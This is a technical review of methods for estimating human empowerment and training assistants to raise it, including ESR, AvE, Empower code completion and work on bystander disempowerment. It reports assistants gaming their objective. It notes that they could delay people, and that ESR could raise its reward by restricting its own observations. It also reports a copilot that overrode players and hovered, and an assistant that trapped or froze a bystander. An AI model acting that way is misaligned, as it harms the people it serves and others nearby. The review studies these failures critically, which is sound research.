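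The argument also fails if an episode ends when the person succeeds. Suppose k is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the assistant can either let the person finish in 5 steps or keep them busy for 20. The constant adds about 2.0 to the total in the first case and 4.4 in the second, so the assistant gains about 2.3 from the delay alone. With a negative k, it would have a reason to hurry the person instead. Making every episode the same length would remove this effect.

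The constant is a bigger problem for measuring influence than for training an assistant. A reading of 0.6 bits could come from a person with 0.6 bits of influence and a constant of zero, or from a person with no influence and a constant of 0.6. The difference between two readings from the same trained networks is still meaningful, because both include the same constant. This is enough to estimate how much influence someone loses with the heating, but comparing people measured by separately trained networks requires knowing the constants.

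The unknown factors can be estimated by averaging exp f over many mismatched pairs. The true ratio averages exactly 1 over these pairs, for the same reason that weighting by base rates gave 1 above, so the average of exp f shows how far the scores are off. The true-or-mismatched loss of Eysenbach and colleagues leaves no unknown factor. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) warns against inserting InfoNCE scores directly into a formula for mutual information because of this factor, and changes the loss so that the network learns the exact ratio.

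### An average over actions, not the largest effect

Myers and colleagues also describe mutual information geometrically. Each action leads to its own distribution over futures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log ratio between two distributions, measures how far that distribution is from the average over all actions. In general, mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action, although Myers and colleagues state that it equals the largest of them.

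The divergence for a single action can be much larger than the mutual information. Suppose a heating system always obeys its two buttons, and a person presses "warm" on 99 days out of 100. On the day they press "cold", the divergence is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because that day is rare. With the same heating system, it would be 1 bit if the person pressed both buttons equally often.

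*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Myers co-wrote, gives the condition under which the geometric claim is correct. It proves that mutual information equals the largest divergence when the person chooses actions in the way that transmits the most information. In its example, one of two actions always leads to state 2, and the other leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.

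| Share of choices for the uncertain action | Divergence, certain action | Divergence, uncertain action | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 2/5 | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |

At the best possible share, 2/5, all the distances are equal, so the average equals the maximum. ESR uses people's real behaviour, which need not satisfy this condition. It therefore measures effective empowerment, which can be well below potential empowerment.

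Someone who never changes the wall colour gets no bits for being able to. Myers and colleagues present this as a strength, because the assistant supports what people do instead of opening up every possible future. But people also leave things alone because they are satisfied with them, as the person with the warm room does, and ESR can't distinguish this from indifference.

The estimate also credits actions with futures they don't cause. Suppose a person decides whether to go out and then puts on a coat or doesn't, and whether they wear it correctly predicts where they will be an hour later 90 per cent of the time. If they go out half the time, wearing the coat or not carries 0.53 bits about the future. The heating control in the first section carried the same amount, but wearing the coat doesn't cause the person to go out. The decision to go out causes both the coat and the walk, but the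 networks learn only that one follows the other.

### Does more influence mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that is meant to connect effective empowerment with how well people do. Let E be the discounted sum of mutual information, and let J be the person's expected reward, averaged over the reward functions they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem states that

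√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where e is 2.718 and β is how reliably the person chooses good actions. A high E would then guarantee a certain minimum reward, J ≥ (e/β)√E. With β = 5 and E = 0.25, the person gets at least 0.27. (E is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.) The theorem has four conditions:

- **Uniform rewards.** To draw a reward function, one divides a fixed total among all the states, with every division equally likely, then shifts and rescales the result. No state is more desirable than another on average.
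- **Every state is reachable.** For some behaviour of the person and the assistant, every state has a positive probability of occurring.
- **A Boltzmann-rational person.** They choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so they make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.
- **A long horizon.** The discount factor γ must be close enough to 1, and the theorem doesn't say how close that is.

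The proof uses the second condition to argue that the starting point stops mattering in the long run. This assumption excludes permanent losses, such as a broken vase or a door that locks behind someone for good, which are the losses a monitor of human influence most needs to detect.

It also relies on the kind of link that the coat illustrates. When the horizon is very long, the direct effect of one action fades, and actions are linked to the future only because they reveal what people want, which shapes everything they do later. The proof therefore bounds the information that actions carry about the future by the information they carry about the reward.

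The next step of the proof appears to have a gap. Myers and colleagues first show that if the values of the available actions differ by at most 1, Boltzmann-rational choices are at most (β/e)² nats less random than a uniform choice. They then multiply this limit by the square of the person's average gain over choosing at random, which can be much smaller than 1. For example, if β = 1 and two actions are worth 1 and 0, with each equally likely to be the better one, the person picks the better action with probability 0.73, so their choice carries 0.11 nats of information about the reward. Their gain over random choice is 0.23, so the formula gives a limit of only (0.23/e)², or 0.007 nats. The proof later uses the full value of 0.73 instead, which raises the limit to 0.07 nats, still below 0.11. The theorem might still hold under its other conditions, but this argument doesn't establish it.

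Uniform rewards are the least realistic of the conditions. Myers and colleagues say that for other reward distributions, the objective would need a correction term that favours states people are more likely to want, but they don't derive one. Ji and colleagues show how the reward distribution affects a similar guarantee of theirs for worlds with finitely many states. The guaranteed reward is proportional to the square root of λ, the variance of the rewards in the direction in which they vary least. If states differ in any way that nobody cares about, λ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

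They also show that the loss can be real. For any number of bits, they construct a world in which a person has roughly that much influence but gains nothing from it under some reward distribution. For example, a wall that can take any of 1,024 colours can give a person 10 bits of influence, which are useless to someone who cares only about the temperature. Like empowerment in the heating example, ESR cannot distinguish useful bits from useless ones.

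### Results with simulated people

Myers and colleagues tested ESR in two settings. In the first, a simulated person walks across a small grid towards a goal while an assistant moves blocks out of the way, one step at a time. They compared ESR with a random assistant and three other methods. One of these, AvE, an earlier method by Du and colleagues, estimates empowerment by simulating random behaviour and measuring how much the final states vary. The other two try to infer the person's goal or reward, and the one that infers the goal is also given a model of the world.

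With 2 blocks, as in the original version of the task, ESR and AvE earned similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With 5, 7 and 10 blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. The methods that infer goals or rewards also failed on all but the easiest version. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

The other setting was Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The simulated person had learned to play by imitation, and the assistant saw the kitchen as an image. The table gives the rewards in three kitchens.

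| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR scored between 21 and 40 per cent more than the random assistant. AvE scored below random in all three kitchens, by a wide margin in two of them. Reward inference scored below random in two, though only negligibly in the coordination ring. Because these methods mostly scored below random, ESR's lead over them is less informative than its lead over the random assistant. The table doesn't include an assistant trained on the true reward, so it doesn't show how much help was possible. The coordination ring results also come from only five training runs.

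In that kitchen, the ESR assistant learned to wait for the person to put an onion into an empty pot, then add another to the same pot. A second pot was already nearly full, and filling it might have produced a dish sooner. The assistant chose the person's pot because that increased the effect of the person's action.

These experiments test the assistant more than the estimate. Neither compares the estimated bits with an exact calculation, which would have been feasible on a small grid. As with universal value functions, an assistant can do well with badly scaled estimates, so its scores are only indirect evidence that the method measures influence correctly.

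Myers and colleagues list several limitations. They tested the method only with simulated players, and real people may behave differently. The assistant has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game, and it learns by trial and error while working with them. The method also assumes that the person and the assistant share the same view of the world. If the assistant can restrict what it observes, it might raise its reward without helping. Greater empowerment can also conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child give up many holiday options, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having one. Finally, reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that reduces a person's influence.

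### The log N ceiling

InfoNCE also provides a direct estimate of mutual information. The estimate is log N minus the average loss, where N is the number of pairs in a batch. On average, it is a lower bound on the true value. Because the loss can't be negative, the estimate can't exceed log N. This limit is 2 bits for a batch of 4 and 8 bits for a batch of 256, so measuring 20 bits would take a batch of more than a million pairs.

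The estimate can also be too low when the true value is below the ceiling, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* points out. Suppose a person has a number of equally likely options, each of which always leads to its own outcome. Even with perfect scores, the network can't tell the true future from another one in the batch that is identical to it. The expected estimates are then:

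| Options | True value | Estimate, batch of 4 | Estimate, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 8 bits | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 2.0 | 7.8 |

If the person with 1,024 options loses half of them, their true influence falls by 1 bit, but the estimate with a batch of 256 falls by only about 0.2 bits. The estimate therefore understates large losses for people with many options.

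This ceiling can affect ESR, even though ESR computes its reward from the scores and perfect scores give the correct ratio for any batch size. Each of its two losses has to account for everything that the state reveals about the future, as well as the action's influence, and in a large environment that can easily exceed the ceiling. The action's influence alone is at most log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits in Overcooked, because a player has six actions and mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the action.

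With 250 houses and a batch of 256, none of the other futures comes from the same house as the true one 36 per cent of the time. The network can then find the true future from the house alone, so knowing which button the person pressed doesn't reduce the loss. Even with perfect scores, subtracting one InfoNCE estimate from the other would give 0.21 bits for the effect of the button, when the true value is 0.64. ESR doesn't make this subtraction, but its networks learn from the same two losses, so training does little to make them represent the person's action accurately. Drawing the mismatched futures from the same house would make the action matter more, but it would also change the base rate in the scores, which cancels only if both losses use the same one.

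Other estimators have no such ceiling but are less stable. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) found that InfoNCE estimates mutual information poorly with a batch of 64. Its main competitor in their tests, NWJ, has less bias but varies much more from sample to sample. They also found that training with NWJ can be unstable because its formula contains an exponential of the scores. They proposed intermediate bounds with less bias than InfoNCE and less variance than NWJ.

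The instability comes from estimating the average of exp f over mismatched pairs, which NWJ needs. For the person with 1,024 options, this average should be 1, but exp f is 1,024 for the one mismatched pair in 1,024 that happens to fit and 0 for the rest. In a sample of 256 mismatched pairs, the average is 0 about 78 per cent of the time and at least 4 otherwise. Any attempt to find ESR's missing constants by averaging over mismatched pairs has the same problem.

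No estimator can avoid the difficulty completely. Suppose 1,000 recorded pairs are all different. They could come from a world with unlimited possible pairs, or from one with only 100 million, all equally likely. A sample of 1,000 from the smaller world would contain a repeat less than 1 per cent of the time, so the two can't be distinguished from the records. But the mutual information in the smaller world is at most log₂ of 100 million, or about 27 bits. A method that guarantees a valid lower bound in every world, with high confidence, therefore can't report more than that from these records, however much influence the person has. Each additional bit requires about 1.4 times as many records, so another 20 bits would require about a thousand times as many. To report more from the same records, a method has to assume something about how the world works.

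## Do assistants that raise estimated influence help people?

An inaccurate estimate of influence may still be good enough to train a useful assistant. The ESR assistant outscored a random one in Overcooked, but its partners were simulated players. Real people have tried two other assistants of this kind, a copilot for a video game and a code completion tool. Both use rough substitutes for empowerment, so if people like them, the reason may have little to do with influence.

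### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds an estimate of the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. Its first test uses a small grid, where heavy blocks surround a simulated person trying to reach a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. It estimates empowerment by running 1,000 random simulations and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states.

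Du and colleagues compared it with an assistant that infers the goal by keeping a list of candidates and updating their probabilities after each move. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as failed after 1,000 steps. These are the results when four blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid:

| Assistant | Success | Mean steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
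| Infers it from two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Raises the spread of final states | 100% | 6.7 |

When the person started in a corner, goal inference did better and succeeded in at least 90 per cent of trials.

Inference failed when the assistant moved a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither did anything useful until time ran out. With a better inference method, the assistant might have treated the waiting as a hint, and a real person would probably have pointed at the block. The 50 and 55 per cent figures therefore reflect this method more than goal inference in general.

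The last row of the table uses the variance of the final states. Du and colleagues designed this substitute for continuous worlds, where counting states is useless because almost every simulation ends in a slightly different one. It works only if random noise is weak and about equally strong everywhere. Suppose a drone pilot's controls contribute a variance of 4 to the drone's final position in calm air, and the air contributes 1. In a gale, the controls contribute 1 and the wind 9. The total is 5 in calm air and 10 in the gale, so the assistant would choose the gale. But if both contributions are normally distributed, the final position contains ½ log₂(1 + 4/1) = 1.16 bits of information about the controls in calm air and only ½ log₂(1 + 1/9) = 0.08 bits in the gale.

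### The copilot that wouldn't land

Du and colleagues then tested the variance measure with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's input if it estimated that another action was much better. The copilot received the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the landing site. Each person practised for 25 games, then played 50 with a copilot trained with an empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it. The order varied between people, and nobody told them how the copilots differed.

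Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also agreed more strongly that they had enough control over the lander with that copilot (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters.

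The user study compares two copilots and reports no success rate for people playing alone. Du and colleagues did test simulated pilots alone. A simulated pilot that chose a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed in 11.6 per cent of games alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, the empowerment bonus made almost no difference.

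Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site, and the empowerment bonus had a weight of only 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Du and colleagues concede that an assistant that mainly pursues empowerment can prevent landing. This is expected, because a craft on the ground has few places left to go and so has low empowerment.

### Rewarding a helper for someone else's choices

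Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices of another agent, the leader. They measure choice in three ways:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given the helper's actions.
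- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its later state, so it is a form of effective empowerment. It needs only observations, whereas AvE needs a simulator. In a random world, however, entropic choice, like the variance measure, counts noise as choice.

In the first test, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, and the leader needs to get through it to reach an apple. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to hold the door open. In the second test, the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor and the leader needs no help. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the corridor, because the leader has fewer choices in a dead end. These helpers stopped blocking it when they looked further ahead. AvE, however, failed at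 least one test whether it looked 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead. It opened the door only at 3, and it blocked the corridor at 3 and 12.

For larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper trained only on the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were trained on its immediate choice than when they were trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helpers get feedback from choice at every step, but learn little from the leader's reward until someone catches the leader.

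All the leaders were artificial agents, and in both games the helper's reward was calculated directly from the leader's policy, which nobody has for a real person. Immediate choice can also fall when someone's situation improves. A person choosing between two meals worth 0.2 each picks either with equal probability, so immediate choice is 1 bit. If one meal's value rises to 1, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 5 picks it 98 per cent of the time. Immediate choice then falls to 0.13 bits, so a helper that maximised it would have a reason to make the better meal worse.

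### Where should a code suggestion stop?

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to code completion. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to stop before that point, using only finished programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model read the text before the cut and calculate the probability of the text that follows, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
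3. Keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^−η, where η is a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and no more.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. Their combined probability is 0.91 after three tokens and 0.46 after four. With η = 0.32 the cut-off is 0.80, so the suggestion stops after the third token. With η = 4 the cut-off is 0.06, so the suggestion continues past the fourth. The main simulated experiments used η = 0.32, but the study with people used η = 4, so the assistant in that study had learned to guess much further ahead.

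Eighteen people took part in that study. Each worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants were versions of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, while the other had no extra training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
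|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference of 14 out of 18 (78 per cent) has a p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give 0.031. The difference in relevance was not significant.

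The acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher with Empower, but the rise was less than two percentage points. Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, so each person accepted about 17, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. People deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion, but Empower's suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22 per cent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 per cent of what they accepted from the other assistant.

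People therefore preferred an assistant that interrupted them less. The paper doesn't report whether they solved more problems or finished sooner with it. Their preference is only weak evidence that they had more influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

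A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, simulated a programmer working on 554 competition problems, writing up to ten tokens at a time and accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestions in between. It solved 17.6 per cent of the problems when the Llama assistant had Empower training, 7.0 per cent when the assistant was trained on fixed 20-token continuations, and 6.4 per cent when the assistant had no extra training. The abstract reports an average gain of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline, but the appendix scores for three assistant models give an average gain of about 117 per cent over the 20-token baseline, or 98 per cent when Llama-3.3-70B simulates the programmer. The tables don't include a programmer working alone, so part of the gain could come from the other assistants hindering the programmer.

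The simulations also show that acceptance rate is a poor measure of usefulness. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 54 per cent of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens and solved 16 per cent of the problems. It accepted 32 per cent of suggestions from the Empower version but solved 28 per cent of the problems.

### Is predictable code unimportant?

Empower is linked to influence by an inequality, in which the mutual information between a person's next token and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that token. If the token is completely predictable, it carries no information about the later text, so by this measure the person loses no influence by letting the assistant write it.

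However, an unpredictable token may not affect the result. A programmer who is equally likely to call a variable "i" or "j" makes a one-bit choice, but the program runs the same either way. A fairly predictable token can matter a great deal. Suppose 95 per cent of programmers write "less than or equal to" at some point in a loop and the other 5 per cent need "less than". The entropy is only 0.29 bits. With a cut-off of 0.80, the assistant will usually fill in the common version, and the 5 per cent will have a bug unless they notice.

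The estimate also reflects human behaviour only indirectly. Gemma-3-27B or Llama-3.3-70B wrote the training programs, depending on the experiment, and the model that judges predictability doesn't see the problem the program is meant to solve. Training never checks whether a programmer can do more after accepting a suggestion. It is plausible that finishing routine code leaves people free to make the important decisions, and the simulated results fit this idea. But a rule to suggest only what the model is confident about would produce the same training data without mentioning empowerment. Empower therefore measures how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to influence over outcomes.

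### When helping one person traps another

Each of these assistants helps one person, or one agent standing in for a person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander who shares the space with the user. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant.

The tests use grids with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander are simulated people who take the shortest path to their own goals, and one person reaching a goal doesn't reduce the other's reward. To estimate a person's empowerment, the simulator tries each of their possible first actions, lets everyone move at random afterwards and records where the person ends up. The estimate is the mutual information between the first action and the final position.

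In one grid, a box and a narrow hallway separated the user from the bystander. The assistant learned to push the box to where it freed the user but shut the bystander in. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more and more often during training. It was rewarded only for the user's empowerment, and a frozen bystander was presumably less likely to get in the user's way.

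To see how much this depended on people's goals, the researchers moved the goals and keys in the hallway grid to make 110 versions. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block the hallway with the box.

A wider test used 400 randomly generated grids. Depending on what the assistant could do, it disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of grids when it maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49 to 96 per cent when it inferred the user's goal, so the problem isn't limited to assistants that maximise empowerment. The generator starts every user in a spot where boxes can trap them, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem would occur in ordinary homes or offices.

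The paper also proves a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the assistant acts harmfully three more times than the reference assistant would, each harmful action reduces the bystander's total empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and everything else it does differently adds back at most 0.5 bits. The bystander then loses at least 3 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1 bits. The result is close to simple arithmetic, but the three numbers are difficult to find out before the harm occurs.

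An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. Maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment worked better. An assistant that did this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 harmful versions of the hallway grid and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than with an assistant that considered only the user, but the user earned less.

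*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, an earlier conference abstract by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), reported extensions of empowerment that help one person "without harming another". In the later results, however, protecting the bystander left the user worse off. Adding the user's and bystander's empowerment together doesn't rule out harm either, since an action that gives the user 1 bit and takes 0.4 bits from the bystander still raises the sum. The assistant would also need to know what actions are available to every bystander, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

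### Inferring the goal or doing without it

The argument for inferring goals is that an assistant that knows what someone wants can stop creating options they don't need. Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is not the best method when the assistant can infer the goal accurately. Their grid results support this, since inference took 2.6 steps with the right candidate goals and empowerment took 4.8.

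An assistant may do better without inferring the person's goal, because the candidate goals may not include the right one and people may not behave as the assistant's model assumes. These risks matter more when failures are harder to recover from. In the same experiment, if a failed trial uses the full 1,000 steps, empowerment takes fewer steps on average than inference when the chance that the true goal is missing from the two candidates is more than about 0.5 per cent. If the person can recover from a failure in 20 steps, that chance has to be more than about 27 per cent. Inference therefore suits familiar tasks where mistakes are easy to fix, while the case for empowerment is stronger when a wrong guess could leave someone stuck.

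An assistant could also combine empowerment with goal inference. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would have solved the trials in which inference failed, because the assistant would have moved the block off the goal, but they did not test this combination. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* suggests combining empowerment with inference about people's general goals or social norms, which might also protect bystanders.

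None of these studies compared empowerment with goal inference using real people or included real people as bystanders. None of the assistants weighted goals by what people want when maximising influence, so the results can't show whether such weights would make an assistant more helpful. The two user studies involved 38 people in short sessions, and neither tested whether using an assistant for longer changes what people can do without it. *Who's in Charge?* recommends interviewing users and following them over several sessions to detect effects that build up over time. For a coding assistant, researchers could compare the range of problems programmers can solve alone before and after several months of using it.

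## How can the influence a person could have be estimated, beyond what they now use?

A programmer who uses an assistant all day may still be able to write the same code alone, or may have lost the ability. Effective empowerment is the same in both cases, because it depends only on what people actually do. It therefore doesn't fall when people lose an option they never use, such as when a door that nobody opens is bricked up.

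Potential empowerment is the largest mutual information that any behaviour available to the person could produce, so it includes options the person never uses. Suppose four rooms open off a hallway, and someone uses only two of them, equally often. Their effective empowerment is 1 bit and their potential empowerment is 2 bits. If a landlord locks the two unused rooms, effective empowerment stays at 1 bit, but potential empowerment falls to 1 bit. Potential empowerment is difficult to estimate because it depends on the effects of behaviour that never occurs.

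### Exact capacity for two actions

Suppose a house has a side door that sticks, so someone who tries it gets outside half the time. Someone who doesn't try it stays inside. A person who tries the door one day in a hundred has an effective empowerment of 0.04 bits, and a person who never tries it has none.

The door works like the earlier example of one certain and one uncertain action, where choices carried the most information if the uncertain action was taken two times in five. Jung, Polani and Stone describe the standard way to find that share, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012):

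1. Give every action the same share.
2. For each action, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its outcomes and the average outcomes under the current shares.
3. Multiply the action's share by 2 to the power of its divergence in bits, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the shares stop changing.

| | Share of tries | Divergence, trying | Divergence, staying | Mutual information |
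|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.21 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.311 bits |
| After one round | 0.46 | 0.24 bits | 0.38 bits | 0.317 bits |
| After two rounds | 0.44 | 0.27 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.322 bits |

The potential empowerment is therefore 0.32 bits. Starting from the person's own habits could give the wrong answer, because an action that starts with a share of zero, like using the unused door, keeps that share in every round and so never enters the calculation.

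In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues interpret potential empowerment in a way that doesn't depend on the person's habits. In their interpretation, an observer must predict where the person will end up without knowing which action they will choose. The safest prediction is the one for which the largest divergence of any action's outcomes is smallest, and that divergence equals the potential empowerment. For the sticking door, the observer should give "outside" a probability of 0.2, because the outcomes of each action then diverge from the prediction by 0.32 bits.

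They also interpret potential empowerment as time saved. In the hallway with four rooms, someone who picks a door at random on each attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a particular room, while someone who picks the right door needs one. The logarithm of the ratio is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In one of their grid experiments, an agent could pick up a key that opened closed-off areas. When its policy sought high potential empowerment, the agent fetched the key and went to the middle of the room. A key can therefore add to potential empowerment before its owner has used it.

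### Plans made in advance

Blahut–Arimoto requires the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions, so it is impractical for long sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a shortcut that keeps only the sequences that contribute most and joins them into longer ones.

Under the traditional definition, the agent must also choose the whole sequence of actions in advance, which understates their influence when chance plays a part. Suppose a train leaves from one of two platforms at random, and a sign shows which. Someone who reads the sign can catch the train or miss it at will, which gives them 1 bit of influence. If they had to pick a platform before arriving, they could catch it only half the time, and their influence would be 0.32 bits, the same as for the sticking door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore define potential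 empowerment for a person who can observe the situation while acting.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid calculating outcome probabilities by working backwards. A network called a decoder sees where the agent started and where it ended up, and guesses which actions it took. The better the guesses, the more information about the actions must be present in the outcome. For a given starting state,

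I(A;S) ≥ H(A) + the average of log₂ q(a|s),

where q(a|s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the action the agent really took. The two sides differ by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, which can't be negative.

If the person tries the sticking door two times in five, H(A) is 0.97 bits. If they are outside, they must have tried the door, and if they are inside, there is a 25 per cent chance that they tried it. A decoder with these probabilities gives the exact answer, 0.32 bits. If the decoder instead assigns a 50 per cent chance that a person who is inside tried the door, the estimate falls to 0.17 bits. If it assigns only a 1 per cent chance, the estimate is −0.37 bits, so an overconfident decoder can produce a negative estimate of a quantity that is never negative.

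The method alternates between training the decoder on recorded outcomes and shifting the agent's choices towards actions the decoder can recover. Each action gets a weight of 2 to the power of its average log₂ q, which is 0.5 for trying the door and 0.75 for staying inside. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.25, gives shares of 0.4 and 0.6. The log₂ of that total is 0.32, which is again the capacity.

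With millions of action sequences, adding up the weights is impractical, so another network learns to predict the logarithm of the total from the state. The prediction takes little compute, but it can exceed the true capacity even though the formula is a lower bound.

Belikov (2026) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that guessing which action caused a change is easier than predicting what will follow from a state, because usually only a few actions could have caused the change, while many futures could follow from the state. The decoder that guesses the action also needs no mismatched pairs, unlike InfoNCE.

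### Treating the world as a noisy linear channel

In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), Zhao and colleagues instead predict outcomes from actions. Their method, LatentGCE, converts states and action sequences into lists of numbers. It assumes that, in this form, the outcome is a matrix multiplied by the actions, plus random noise, and it learns the matrix from samples. The matrix's singular values show how strongly the actions affect each independent direction, and a formula then gives the capacity.

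Suppose a drone's controls have a strength of 2 sideways and 1 vertically, the noise has a variance of 1 in each direction, and the total variance of the control signals can't exceed 1. The capacity is the largest value of

½ log₂(1 + 4p₁) + ½ log₂(1 + p₂), with p₁ + p₂ = 1.

The best split gives 0.875 of the variance to sideways movement and 0.125 to vertical movement, for a total capacity of 1.17 bits. Doubling the permitted variance or halving the noise would raise this capacity even if the drone stayed the same. With no noise, the capacity would be infinite, because every tiny difference in position would count as a separate outcome.

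A linear approximation can also miss large effects. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, point out that earlier controllers approximate the world around a path on which the agent does nothing. Near that path, a door handle seems useless, because a slight turn doesn't release the latch. Their method searches for a better path while estimating empowerment. Using it, a simulated hopping robot recovered from a fall and settled into a stable crouch, without any reward for getting up.

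### Using skills to measure options

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) presents Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), a method for larger environments. It treats a state as empowering if an agent can do many distinguishable things from there. A skill is a policy with an extra input z, a random list of numbers that stays the same while the skill runs. One network provides the policy for every z. The policy also takes the current state as input, so a skill can react to events.

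A classifier looks at the state s₀ where a skill started and a later state s₊, and estimates which z was in use. It learns by picking the true z out of a batch, using InfoNCE. The skill policy then earns a reward of

log [ q(z|s₀,s₊) / p(z) ],

where q is the probability the classifier gives to the true z, and p is the probability of drawing that z in the first place. Skills earn more when their outcomes are easier to tell apart.

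The expected value of this reward can't exceed potential empowerment, because imperfect skills and an imperfect classifier can only lower it. Suppose a junction has eight exits and the agent has learned four skills, each always leading to a different exit. Potential empowerment is 3 bits, but these skills transmit only 2 bits. If the classifier gives the true skill a probability of 0.8, the estimate falls to log₂(0.8/0.25), or 1.68 bits.

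A separate policy looks for states where the skills have high values. Its reward in each state is the average predicted value of eight randomly drawn skills starting there. An episode combines the two policies:

1. The seeking policy runs for 100 steps, and the system records the state it reaches.
2. The system draws a random z, and the skill policy runs from that state for the rest of the episode.
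3. The classifier trains on the outcomes, and the skill policy trains on the classifier's scores.
4. The seeking policy trains on the average value of the skills.

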